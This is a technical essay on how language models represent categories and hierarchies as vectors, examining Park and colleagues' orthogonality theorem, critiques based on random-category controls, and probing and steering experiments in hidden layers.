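Other solutions fit the assumption equally well. An inner product in n dimensions has n(n + 1)/2 free numbers, and the right angles among n separable concepts fix only n(n − 1)/2 of them. That leaves n numbers undetermined, which is 2,048 in Gemma-2B. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for this choice.

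After whitening, most of the 27 contrasts in Llama-2 were nearly orthogonal. Random vectors would be too, so the exceptions are more informative. Most were pairs of related contrasts, such as different verb forms or different pairs of languages. Training may also favour some coordinates without requiring them. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* describes a theoretical model in which gradient descent makes independent concepts almost orthogonal under the ordinary dot product. Yao and colleagues accordingly treat the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations count as the same.

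### How a category gets a length

Word pairs cannot define the concept "is an animal". "King" and "queen" differ only in sex, but no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. "Table" and "oak", for example, differ from "dog" in many other ways. Pairs also cannot capture a concept with more than two values, such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish}.

Park and colleagues therefore use sets in their later theory. Each category w has a set Y(w) of all the tokens that belong to it, so Y(mammal) includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". A category z is nested under w if Y(z) is a subset of Y(w). A contrast is nested under w if both of its sides are in w or both are outside it. For example, dog/cat is nested under "mammal" because both sides are mammals, and oak/eagle is nested under it because neither side is. The contrast dog/eagle is not nested under "mammal", because only one side is a mammal.

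A direction v is a linear representation of w if adding αv to any activation, for any α > 0,

- raises the probability that the next word belongs to w, and
- leaves unchanged the probabilities for every concept that is separable from w or nested under it.

The condition on nested concepts is new. It has a strong consequence, which we can derive in a few steps. Suppose v represents "animal". Adding αv changes the log odds of "dog" against "cat" by

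α v · (g(dog) − g(cat))

The contrast dog/cat is nested under "animal", so adding v must not change the odds of "dog" against "cat", which means v · g(dog) = v · g(cat). The same holds for any two animal words, and for any two words that are not animals. If "dog" had a projection of 5 and "cat" one of 4, adding v once would multiply the odds of "dog" against "cat" by e, about 2.7. The direction would then represent a mixture of "animal" and "dog rather than cat".

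Animal words must also have a larger projection than other words, since adding v has to make animals more likely. Give v length 1 and call the gap b. Shifting all unembedding vectors by the same amount doesn't affect the predictions, so we can place the origin where the non-animal words have projection 0. Then

v · g(y) = b if y is in Y(w), and 0 if it is not.

If n category directions are independent, a single origin works for all of them. In practice, Park and colleagues put the origin at the mean of the vocabulary's vectors, because a random word belongs to few categories and its projection onto most category directions should be near zero.

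The gap gives the direction a natural length, b_w. The category vector v_w is the direction scaled to that length, so its dot product with every word in the category is b_w². All animal words can be pictured as lying on a flat sheet that is perpendicular to v_animal and passes through its tip. Subtracting one category from another is meaningful only because the lengths are fixed, since otherwise either direction could be stretched by any amount. The contrast between birds and mammals, for example, is v_bird − v_mammal.

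Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, so an exact category vector would have to satisfy roughly 256,000 equations with only 2,048 unknowns. Park and colleagues expect training to produce approximate solutions, in which the projections scatter around b for words in the category and around 0 for other words, with a spread that is small compared with b.

### Concepts with several values

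The theory represents a concept with several values as a polytope whose corners are the values' category vectors. The polytope is the convex hull of these vectors, so it includes every point between them. For {mammal, bird, fish} it is a triangle, and adding "reptile" can make it a tetrahedron. The definition also covers unnatural concepts such as {dog, sandwich, running}.

Park and colleagues also prove that if a concept's values can take any combination of probabilities, its polytope is a simplex, which means that no corner lies in the flat space through the others. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish were on one line, no movement along it could make fish more likely without changing the odds of mammal against bird. If the vectors form a triangle, moving towards the fish corner at right angles to the opposite side makes fish more likely and leaves those odds unchanged.

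This prediction rules out very little, because a few points in thousands of dimensions almost always form a simplex. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more broadly that the theory's polytopes and right angles appear practically everywhere.

### The hierarchical orthogonality theorem

The theorem has four parts. The symbol ⊥ means "is at right angles to".

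- (a) v_w ⊥ v_z − v_w, if z is nested under w. The step from "animal" to "mammal" is at right angles to "animal".
- (b) v_w ⊥ v_z₁ − v_z₀, if z₀ and z₁ are both nested under w. The difference between "bird" and "mammal" is at right angles to "animal".
- (c) v_w₁ − v_w₀ ⊥ v_z₁ − v_z₀, if z₀ and z₁ are both nested under w₁ or both under w₀. The difference between "animal" and "plant" is at right angles to the difference between "bird" and "mammal".
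- (d) v_w₁ − v_w₀ ⊥ v_w₂ − v_w₁, if w₂ is nested under w₁ and w₁ under w₀. The step from "animal" to "mammal" is at right angles to the step from "mammal" to "dog".

The proof of part (a) goes as follows:

1. All words in w have the same projection on v_w, whether or not they are in z. Adding v_w therefore does not change the odds of z against the rest of w.
2. The difference v_z − v_w has the projection b_z² − b_w² on words in z, −b_w² on the other words in w, and 0 on words outside w. Adding it shifts probability from the rest of w to z and leaves the odds within each group alone. It therefore represents the contrast between the rest of w and z.
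3. Under the causal inner product, a vector that doesn't affect a contrast is at right angles to the vector that represents it. Hence v_w · (v_z − v_w) = 0.

Part (b) follows from subtracting one case of part (a) from another. Part (d) follows because the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" are both at right angles to the step from "mammal" to "dog". Part (c) also requires the vector for "plant" to be at right angles to the difference between "bird" and "mammal", which follows from the reasoning in step 3.

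Step 3 does not follow from equal projections alone. Suppose that all mammal words lie at (1, 1), all bird words at (1, −0.5) and all other words at the origin. The vectors v_animal = (1, 0) and v_mammal = (0.6, 1.2) satisfy every condition on the projections. v_animal has a dot product of 1 with both kinds of animal word. v_mammal has a dot product of 1.8, its squared length, with mammal words and 0 with bird words. But the step from v_animal to v_mammal is (−0.4, 1.2), which is at 108° to v_animal. If we change coordinates so that the mammal words stay at (1, 1) and the bird words move to (1, −1), then v_mammal becomes (1, 1) and the step becomes (0, 1), which is at a right angle to v_animal.

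The theorem therefore depends on having the right coordinates, which whitening only estimates. Park and colleagues also proved the earlier result, that the directions for reading and changing a contrast coincide, only for contrasts made of word pairs. Step 3 applies it to "mammals against other animals", which has no such pairs, so the proof does not cover this case. The theorem also does not limit how far the angle can be from 90° when the projections are only roughly equal.

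### An example in three dimensions

Let v_animal = (3, 0, 0), v_mammal = (3, 4, 0) and v_bird = (3, 0, 4).

| Pair of vectors | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| "animal" and the step to "mammal", (0, 4, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| "animal" and the step to "bird", (0, 0, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| "animal" and "bird" minus "mammal", (0, −4, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| "animal" and "mammal" | 9 | 0.6 |
| "mammal" and "bird" | 9 | 0.36 |

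The category vectors are not at right angles, because they share components. "Mammal" contains "animal", so the two have a cosine of 0.6. "Bird" also contains "animal", and the parts that "mammal" and "bird" add to it are at right angles here, so their dot product of 9 is the squared length of "animal". Park and colleagues suggest that this overlap makes it hard for sparse autoencoders to separate a parent from its children, and that "animal" together with the steps to its children would be a cleaner set of features. The ideal dictionary for "starts with S" and "short" had the same form.

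The similarity of siblings is hard to reconcile with the strict definition, however. Adding v_mammal must not change the odds of "robin" against "oak", because neither is a mammal. By the reasoning of step 3, v_mammal is then at right angles to v_bird − v_plant, so it has the same dot product with "bird" as with "plant", and "mammal" should be no more similar to "bird" than to "plant". In the corrected two-dimensional example, which meets all the conditions exactly, "mammal" at (1, 1) and "bird" at (1, −1) are at right angles. Park and colleagues nevertheless predict that siblings have similar vectors, and their measurements on WordNet agree. Real category vectors therefore cannot fit the strict theory exactly, perhaps because adding a real mammal vector also raises the odds of birds against plants.

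### Must the animal vector be neutral between mammals and birds?

Park and colleagues require neutrality because a vector that also changed the odds of "mammal" against "bird" would represent a mixture of concepts. This is a sensible definition of an isolated concept, but it doesn't show that a model has or needs such a vector. In ordinary text, evidence that the next word is an animal is rarely neutral. A sentence about a visit to the vet, for example, makes "dog" much more likely relative to "pelican". The difference between the average activation before animal words and the average before other words would therefore also favor some animals over others. It could still be a good probe and a useful steering vector, even though it doesn't meet the definition.

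Equal projections also mean that "penguin" is exactly as much a bird as "robin". People, however, tend to regard robins as better examples of birds. The theory can allow for such differences only along directions other than the bird vector.

Adding a vector raises a separate problem. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), three of whose authors also proposed the category theory, argues that a flat geometry cannot capture how meaning is arranged in these spaces. Suppose that a model gives "father" a probability of 0.6, "mother" 0.1 and "friend" 0.3. A male-female vector is supposed to change only the sex of the person, by lowering the score of "father" and raising that of "mother" by the same amount. But when enough of the vector has been added to make the two equally likely, each has a probability of 0.31, and "friend" has risen to 0.38. It returns to 0.3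 only when "father" and "mother" have fully swapped probabilities.

Park and colleagues found leaks of this kind in Gemma-3-4B. When they steered it towards third-person verbs such as "maintains", a lot of probability went to the unrelated word "to" at intermediate steering strengths. Their alternative, dual steering, takes the average of all unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities, and moves this average, rather than the activation, in a straight line. In the example, probability then passes directly from "father" to "mother".

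An exact animal vector would not leak in this way, because adding it would preserve the relative odds among animals and among non-animals. The difference between two category vectors would leak. For example, adding v_bird − v_mammal raises the scores of birds, lowers those of mammals and leaves all other scores unchanged.

### Is a concept a set of single tokens?

The theory identifies a category with the tokens that belong to it, so two concepts with the same tokens must have the same vector. Philosophers' standard example of concepts that apply to the same things but differ in meaning is "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys". Membership is also all or nothing, so "bat" and "seal" either belong to Y(animal) or do not, whatever the sentence is about. An animal whose name the tokenizer splits into several pieces has no single token to include in the set.

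Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, objects that such sets ignore the attributes that make something a bird, such as having feathers and laying eggs. Xiong gives each attribute a direction and a threshold, so that everything with the attribute lies on one side of a boundary. A concept is the region where all its attributes hold. Adding an attribute makes the region smaller, so a more specific concept lies inside a more general one without any need for right angles.

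To test this, Xiong took animals, plants, foods, events and kinds of cognition from WordNet and used GPT-4o to choose the attributes and label which items have them. The vector for an item was the last hidden state, averaged over its tokens and its synonyms, so names of more than one token, such as "German shepherd", could be included. For animals in Llama-3.1-8B, directions from LDA recovered the attributes with an average F1 of 82.5%, against 45.3% for random directions. Xiong then predicted which concepts are nested under which by checking whether the attributes that stand out in one are also strong in the other. This gave an F1 of 77.1%, against 47.3% for random directions and 66.7% for a method based on category means.

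Any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes, even a random one, produces a lattice of concepts, an ordering in which any two have a closest common generalisation and a closest common specialisation, so the lattice itself is not evidence about models. The evidence comes from the F1 scores, which show that attributes carry a good deal of information about nesting. Xiong did not compare the method with the category vectors of Park and colleagues, so the scores are not evidence for one account over the other.

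Some concepts have no suitable tokens. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example of a concept without specific word pairs. Sets of tokens don't work for truthfulness either, because a word such as "Paris" can complete a true sentence or a false one. The paper also notes that one pair can fit several concepts, since "king" and "queen" differ in sex but are also different chess pieces. Lee and colleagues add that word pairs do not extend naturally to features such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers found with a sparse autoencoder.

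### Only the last layer

The derivation applies only to the last layer, because every step uses the fact that the final activation determines the odds between words through a dot product. In earlier layers, more attention and MLP blocks come between the activation and the scores, so adding a vector there doesn't change the odds in such a simple way. The whitening is also specific to the last layer, because it comes from the unembedding vectors, which apply only there. Park and colleagues call the geometry of the internal layers an important open question.

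The final activation is also used to predict the next word, which often doesn't name what the text is about. After "A robin is a", the model is about to produce a category word, and a bird vector can raise the score of "bird". But after "A robin", the likely next word is "is". The model may well represent the robin as a bird at that point, but the theory does not cover that representation.

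## Testing the geometry of nested categories against random controls

The theory predicts that a parent category's vector is at a right angle to the difference between its child's vector and its own. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for almost a thousand categories in Gemma-2B and found right angles throughout. Critics then found the same pattern for categories made of random words. Both findings can be correct, because much of the pattern follows from how the vectors are computed. Better evidence that the model has learned something about categories comes from words left out of the fitting and from the similarity between sibling categories.

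### From WordNet to category vectors

WordNet arranges sets of synonyms in a hierarchy. A category here contains the words in its own set and in every set below it, so "dog" belongs to both "mammal" and "animal". Park and colleagues added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept only words that are a single token in Gemma's vocabulary. They then dropped every category with fewer than 50 words, which left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories.

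Let m be the mean of the whitened vectors of a category's words, and C_w their covariance around that mean. The estimate is

q = C_w⁻¹m / ‖C_w⁻¹m‖

v_w = (q · m) q

This is a variant of LDA. It finds a direction along which the category's words are far from the centre of the vocabulary but close to one another, because the theory requires their projections to be equal. With 2,048 dimensions, C_w has about two million distinct entries, and some categories have only 50 words to estimate them from. Park and colleagues therefore used a standard estimator that pulls C_w towards a multiple of the identity matrix, which also pulls v_w towards the plain mean m. They found that m itself gives more scattered projections, but they consider it an adequate approximation for calculations by hand, and the calculations below use it too.

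### Words left out of the fitting

If a category vector exists, the ratio (v_w · g(y)) / ‖v_w‖² should be near 1 for every word y in the category and near 0 for other words. The ratio averages exactly 1 over the words used for fitting, whatever they mean, because v_w · m = (q · m)² = ‖v_w‖². It averages about 0 over random words because the origin is at the mean of the vocabulary. The prediction can therefore be tested only on members of the category that were not used for fitting.

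Park and colleagues fitted each category's vector on a random 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%. For most noun categories, the held-out words projected near 1, compared with near 0 in the shuffled control. The result therefore depends on which vector belongs to which word, and neither whitening nor high dimensionality can explain it.

However, the test is easier to pass because the word lists contain several forms of the same word. If "dog", "dogs", "Dog" and "Dogs" are all in the list and one is held out, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set. Their vectors are probably similar, and shuffling destroys that similarity too. Park and colleagues do not report keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the split. A stricter split would do this, and would show how well the vector for "mammal" fits a mammal when no form of its name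 is in the training set.

### Changing the parent but not the child

Adding the contrast between plants and animals to an activation should make animal words more likely relative to plant words, without changing the odds of reptile words relative to mammal words. Park and colleagues scaled three such contrasts to length 1 and calculated the change in log odds for every pair of words with one from each side. The table gives the mean change, with the standard deviation across pairs in brackets.

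| Contrast added | Change for that contrast | Nested contrast | Change for the nested contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 (1.17) | mammal to reptile | −0.06 (1.22) |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 (1.11) | crystal to food | 0.38 (1.54) |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 (0.95) | athlete to player | −0.15 (1.14) |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. The change is the same for every text.

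The means in the last column fit the theory, but the standard deviations do not fit its strict form, in which the odds between every pair of animal words stay the same. If the changes follow a bell curve, about a third of the mammal-reptile pairs shift by more than 1.2 either way, which multiplies or divides their odds by more than 3. The difference between two words drawn at random from the whole vocabulary would have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, along any direction of length 1, because whitening gives the vocabulary a variance of 1 in every direction. Mammal-reptile pairs are therefore only slightly less scattered than random pairs.

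The table also has no shuffled control, and it needs one because Park and colleagues fitted these vectors on all the words, including the ones in the table. A whitened word vector has an average squared length of 2,048, and random ones are nearly orthogonal, so the mean of 50 random words has a squared length of about 2,048/50 = 41. The difference between two such means has a length of about √82, or 9. Adding that difference, scaled to length 1, raises the log odds of one group against the other by about 9, even though both groups are random. For groups of 500 words, the increase is about 2.9. Each word contributes equally to its group's mean, so words in the same group have about the same projection on this direction, and contrasts between them change little on average. Random groups would therefore produce the same pattern as the table, with numbers that depend on the sizes of the groups.

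### Right angles in WordNet, and the objection to them

To test part (a) of the theorem, Park and colleagues computed the cosine between each parent's vector and the step from parent to child. The cosines were close to 0 across the noun hierarchy. The cosines for part (d), between the step from grandparent to parent and the step from parent to child, were also close to 0. The same pattern held for verb categories, and largely held for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B. Without whitening, the cosines for Gemma were no longer near 0. This is consistent with the theory, which requires the causal inner product, but also with the view that whitening itself makes the vectors nearly perpendicular.

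That view first appeared in a forum post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, which ran the original code on two new sets of words. One set had six emotions, including joy and sadness, with a list of words for each. The other had five meaningless categories of roughly 100 words each, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "submarine". Plots of the nonsense categories showed the same right angles and polytopes as plots of mammals, birds and fish. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues expanded the post into *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, which adds a theoretical argument and a further test. They replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones, as in an untrained model, and the animal categories still produced the same figures.

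The plots make random categories look orderly because they show the same words that were used to fit the directions. The mean of 100 random whitened vectors has a length of √(2,048/100), or 4.5. Those 100 words therefore have projections of about 4.5 on the direction of the mean, while other words have projections around 0, both with a standard deviation of about 1. New words added to the category at random would also have projections around 0, but the plots don't include any. One reader of the expanded post made a similar point about the original plots, in which mammal words score high on "animal" and "mammal" because they helped to define both axes.

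The example of joy and sadness is less convincing. Joy words lay around 0 on the sadness axis, and Golechha and colleagues argue that opposites should lie on the negative side. But the theory predicts 0 for every word outside a category, and opposites can still have things in common. For example, both "joy" and "sadness" become more likely after "I was overcome with". Park pointed out in a reply that the plot also contained no estimate of the vector for joy. When he computed it from Golechha and colleagues' word lists, joy and sadness had a cosine of 0.22, about ten standard deviations above what random vectors would give, as expected for two subcategories of "emotion".

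### Six tokens and some invented categories

Golechha and colleagues also explain why made-up hierarchies satisfy the theorem. Imagine a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, whose whitened vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other. Call a, b and c "bleggs" and call d, e and f "rubes". Among the bleggs, call a a "lant" and b a "nant". None of these names means anything. Taking averages as the category vectors gives

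v_blegg = (a + b + c)/3

v_rube = (d + e + f)/3

v_lant = a

v_nant = b

The vector v_blegg has a dot product of 1/3 with every blegg and 0 with every rube, and its squared length is 3/9 = 1/3. It is therefore an exact category vector by the definition of Park and colleagues. The first three parts of the theorem hold exactly as well:

- (a) v_blegg · (v_lant − v_blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- (b) v_blegg · (v_lant − v_nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
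- (c) (v_blegg − v_rube) · (v_lant − v_nant) = (1/3 − 1/3) − (0 − 0) = 0

The post uses the sum a + b + c as the vector for "blegg". This vector has the right direction but the wrong length, so part (a) comes to 1 − 3 = −2. Dividing the sum by 3 fixes the example, and the argument still works. If we add a middle level, such as a category containing just a and b, part (d) holds too.

The same calculation works for any nested lists of words with orthonormal vectors. Whitening makes the vectors of a small enough vocabulary orthonormal, apart from a slight correction for centring that does not affect the results above. Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions, so its word vectors cannot all be orthogonal. But a typical category has far fewer words than the model has dimensions, and a few hundred random vectors would be nearly orthogonal, so the theorem would hold approximately for any categories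 one invents.

### Why polytopes come almost free

The polytopes have a simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on whitening or nested lists. Four points form a tetrahedron unless the fourth lies in the plane of the other three. It always does in two dimensions. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, the flat space through a handful of points has zero volume, so another random point has essentially no chance of landing in it. Any handful of category vectors will therefore form a simplex, whether the categories are kinds of animal or nonsense lists.

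Having many categories barely changes this. If the polytope formed by the other category vectors has fewer than 2,048 corners, it is flat in at least one direction, so the chance that a new vector falls inside it is again zero. Golechha and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi which implies that for random points the chance stays negligible until there are more than 2^1000 corners.

In his reply, Park says the contribution is instead giving category vectors a length, from which the polytopes follow. The existence of the polytopes is not evidence for the theory. The theory also makes a stronger prediction, which could fail, that the words of each category cluster at their corner of the polytope. Park describes the actual words as "slightly dispersed" around the corners, but testing the prediction requires held-out words, for the same reason as before.

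### What the published controls add

The first version of the paper by Park and colleagues dates from 3 June 2024. The first critical post was online by late September, and the second version of the paper followed on 9 October. Park agreed that the original experiments "lacked sufficient baselines" and wrote that the second version added them in response to the critique. The expanded critique, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, still calls the results ["trivially true in high-dimensional spaces"] and does not discuss the new baselines. In their talk at the same conference, Park and colleagues still described hierarchy as orthogonality, now with the shuffled comparison beside it.

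One control replaces the parent with a randomly chosen category r. The cosine between r and v_child − r was far from 0, which Park and colleagues take as a sign that the right angles are not just a product of high dimensions. But this cosine would be far from 0 even if all unrelated vectors were orthogonal. If v_child and r are at right angles and equally long, it is −1/√2, or about −0.71. The control does answer a simple form of the objection about high dimensions, because part (a) requires the parent and child to overlap, with a dot product equal to the parent's squared length. Random vectors have no such overlap, so it must come from something else.

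Nested word lists can produce a right angle even when the vectors are unrelated to the words' meanings. When Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors, the cosines for part (a) stayed near 0. Suppose a parent has 200 random words, of which 80 also belong to the child. The parent's squared length is 2,048/200 = 10.24. Only the 80 shared words contribute to the dot product of parent and child, which is 80 × 2,048/(200 × 80), or 10.24 again. The two are equal, so the step from parent to child is at a right angle to the parent. This is the same cancellation as in the blegg example, and it makes the original finding of near-zero cosines very weak evidence on its own.

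To break the nesting, Park and colleagues then fitted each category on its own random 70% of words, so that a word used for "mammal" might not be used for "animal". The real vectors stayed near 0, while the shuffled ones moved to about −0.2. Redoing the sums for the example shows where that number comes from:

1. The parent now uses 140 words and the child 56, with about 39 words in common.
2. The parent's squared length rises to 2,048/140 = 14.6, because an average over fewer random vectors is longer.
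3. The dot product of parent and child is still about 10.2, so the dot product of the parent with the step is 10.2 − 14.6 = −4.4.
4. The parent has a length of 3.8 and the step a length of 5.5, so the cosine is −4.4/(3.8 × 5.5), or −0.21.

The correct baseline for this procedure is therefore about −0.2, not the roughly 0.02 expected for two random vectors. The real vectors clearly differ from it, so "trivially true" is too strong. However, a component shared by all the words can easily bring the cosine back towards 0. Suppose the 200 words in the example share a component with a squared length of 100. This adds 100 to both the parent's squared length and its dot product with the child, so the difference between the two is still −4.4. But the parent's length rises from 3.8 to 10.7, and the cosine shrinks to −0.07. A stronger common component would bring it even closer to 0.

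So the 70% control shows that the words in a real category share a component that is large compared with the sampling noise, which the held-out words had already largely shown. This component need not be specific to the category. Gemma's vocabulary includes word fragments, pieces of code and tokens from many languages, and ordinary English nouns may differ from all of these in the same way. Shuffling across the vocabulary removes that shared component along with everything else. The critics' nonsense lists consist of ordinary English nouns, so they might also stay near 0 if each list were fitted on its own 70%. Neither paper reports this experiment.

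Averaging makes right angles likely for real categories too. If each word under "animal" belongs to exactly one child category, the animal mean is the average of the children's means, weighted by their numbers of words. Suppose half the words are mammals with a mean projection of 6 on the animal direction, and the other half have a mean projection of 4. The animal mean is then 5, and the steps from it to the two children's means have projections of +1 and −1, which cancel. With plain means, the weighted projections of the steps always cancel, whatever the inner product. Only the deviations of individual children from 0 can therefore be evidence against the theory, and a plot centred on 0 is partly a result of the arithmetic.

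### Similar siblings

Sibling categories such as "mammal" and "bird" provide a cleaner test because they have few words in common. Park and colleagues compared the cosine between every pair of noun categories with the distance between them in WordNet. Categories close together in the hierarchy, including siblings, had similar vectors. In the shuffled control, a child's vector still resembled those of its parent and grandparent because they share words, but siblings' vectors were nearly orthogonal.

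Different forms of the same word can't explain this result, since "dog" and "dogs" both belong to the mammal category. Words that belong to two sibling categories can't explain it either, because shuffling doesn't change the word lists. A component common to all English nouns would make every pair of noun categories more similar, not just the close ones. This result is the hardest of the paper's geometric results to attribute to the method. The cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness follows the same pattern.

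But siblings can be similar without right angles, as long as related words have related vectors. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a hierarchical geometry from word statistics without exactly orthogonal concept directions. One could test whether the right angles depend on WordNet's hierarchy by dividing the animals in ways that cut across it, such as into pets and wild animals or by the first letter of their names, and fitting each group on its own 70% of words. If these groups gave cosines as close to 0 as mammals and birds do, right angles would be a property of subsets in general. The theory already treats any subset of a category as nested under it. Park and colleagues acknowledge this but say they are mainly interested in natural semantic hierarchies. None of their controls separates these hierarchies from other ways of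 grouping related words.

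## Categories and hierarchies inside the hidden layers

The last layer's word vectors leave out names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", and "bat" has the same vector in a text about caves as in one about baseball. Activations in the hidden layers have neither limitation, because attention can gather information about a long name at its last token, and the activation at "bat" depends on the words before it. But the theory of category vectors does not cover these layers, so researchers have to rely on experiments.

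### Words and categories as clouds

A word's activation changes with its context, so its activations across contexts form a cloud of points. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared the activations of about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt with their activations in prompts about, for example, the words' sensory properties. No direction dominated these shifts, as the largest accounted for only 7% to 15% of their variance. The shifts still followed a pattern. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, and the shifts in one model predicted those of held-out words in another better than chance. A concept vector computed from one kind of sentence is therefore only approximately right for others.

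A category's cloud is the set of its members' activations. Its centroid is their mean, and its radius R is their typical distance from the centroid. Its effective dimension D measures how many directions the variation is spread over. One way to compute it is to divide the square of the summed variances by the sum of their squares. Four directions with variances 4, 4, 4 and 4 give D = 4, while variances of 13, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.5. A prototype classifier, such as the one in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026), assigns a new activation to the category whose centroid it matches best, without training any weights.

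Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, derived how the shape of the clouds determines whether a few examples are enough to learn a category. In the simplest case, two clouds have the same R and D, their centroids are a distance Δ apart, and they vary in unrelated directions. A classifier that has seen one example of each is right with probability Φ(z), where z = √D (Δ/R)²/2 and Φ is the normal distribution function. If the centroids are half a radius apart, the classifier is right 84% of the time for D = 64 and 98% for D = 256. Extra dimensions help because they make the random deviations of two examples from their centroids closer to perpendicular, so the deviations interfere less.

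In *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models*, Schrage, Irie and Sompolinsky (2024) applied this theory to LLaMA-3-8B and found that the clouds' geometry varies across layers in ways specific to language models. Measurements like these need a shuffled control, because even random groups of words have centroids some distance apart.

The layer that separates categories best seems to depend on the categories. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* that texts on six scientific topics were linearly separable in 11 models, and more clearly so in deeper layers. Word counts alone could probably separate such topics, but they can't explain why separation improves with depth, since the words are the same at every layer. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning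 in Large Language Models* (2024) found that representations of multiple-choice exam questions clustered by subject in early layers and by the letter of the answer in late ones. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found the strongest signals for relations between words, such as "is a kind of", in the middle layers.

### Recovering distances in WordNet

Separate clouds for birds and mammals don't show that both are inside a larger category. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the whole noun hierarchy at once. For each pair of nouns they counted the links on the shortest path between them in WordNet, d_ij, and looked for a matrix B such that

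‖(h_i − h_j)B‖² ≈ d_ij

B reduces each activation to 200 numbers. Squared length matches the number of links between two points in a tree if every link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others. For example, two siblings, each one step from their parent, differ by a vector with squared length 1 + 1 = 2, and there are two links between them. The probe is therefore fitted to find coordinates in which the steps are perpendicular. It can only approximate them, because 200 dimensions have room for only 200 perpendicular steps and WordNet has tens of thousands of links.

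The data contained 35,352 noun entries, with about a fifth of each category held out for testing. Each model's score is the correlation, in its best layer, between predicted and true distances among the held-out nouns.

| Model | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Speech model, 94 million parameters | Music | 0.07 |
| Speech model, 315 million | French speech | 0.13 |
| Speech model, 315 million | English speech | 0.15 |
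| Pythia, 70 million | Text | 0.12 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | Text | 0.29 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Text | 0.42 |

The speech models processed recordings of the nouns and provide a rough baseline for the effect of shared words. A model trained on music has no information about what English words mean, but "dog" and "hunting dog" sound alike and are also close in WordNet. The smallest Pythia model did no better than the model trained on French speech, so its score may reflect little more than shared words. Llama 2 clearly did better, although its correlation of 0.42 accounts for only about 18% of the variation in distance.

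Scores in the text models rose towards the middle layers and then fell, so the tokens' input vectors cannot explain the whole result. Orhan and colleagues did not include static word vectors learned from the same text, which would be a stricter baseline. They also did not find that broad categories form first during training. For example, primates and rodents did not separate before dogs and cats did.

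The 200 dimensions for word meaning in Llama 2 and the 200 that a similar probe found for grammar overlap by 0.038 to 0.042, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). Two random subspaces of that size in the 5,120 dimensions of the larger Llama 2 model would overlap by 200/5,120, or 0.039. The two subspaces are therefore as unrelated as random ones, with no sign that the model separates them any further.

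### From "Babe Ruth" to "baseball player"

These correlations show what a probe can read, not what the model uses. To test use, Sakata, Ito and colleagues, in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, derived directions from the model's own computation and then steered with them. They call the method Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE):

1. Run the model on a prompt that asks for the parent category of "Babe Ruth". Record s, the activation at the last token of the name in an earlier layer, and o, the mean activation over the tokens of "baseball player" in a later layer. In Llama-3.1-8B these are layers 12 and 21.
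2. Approximate the computation between the two as o ≈ Ws + b. W is the average, over eight examples, of a table showing how much each coordinate of o changes when one slightly changes each coordinate of s.
3. Map parents back to the earlier layer with W†(o − b), where W† is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only its 160 strongest directions. The average over known children of parent c, scaled to length 1, is the concept vector v_c.
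4. To recover the parent of a new item with activation a, choose the c with the largest v_c · a.
5. To change the parent from c to c′, add β‖h‖(v_c′ − v_c) to the name's activation h in every layer, where β is about 0.1.

An average of the activations of all baseball players would include everything they have in common. Going through the parent favours the parts of the child's activation that affect how the model represents the answer.

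The data covered places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and each item had exactly one parent. Sakata and colleagues kept only relations that the model already answered correctly. For places, they fitted the map on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the five domains. The support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier trained on the activations of the child items.

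| Method | Correct parent recovered | Steering succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the children | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| SVM | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| LHE | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Control | 0.007 (shuffled parents) | 0.0014 (random directions) |

The random directions had the same length as the real ones, so the size of the push cannot explain the steering. The control with shuffled parents is weaker than it looks because it assigns every test item a wrong parent, so any method that usually finds the right one must score near zero. It also doesn't show how much the names themselves reveal about the parents. "Bukit Panjang", for example, looks Southeast Asian even to someone who has never heard of it. The SVM had the same clues but recovered fewer parents, which suggests that the clues don't explain LHE's advantage.

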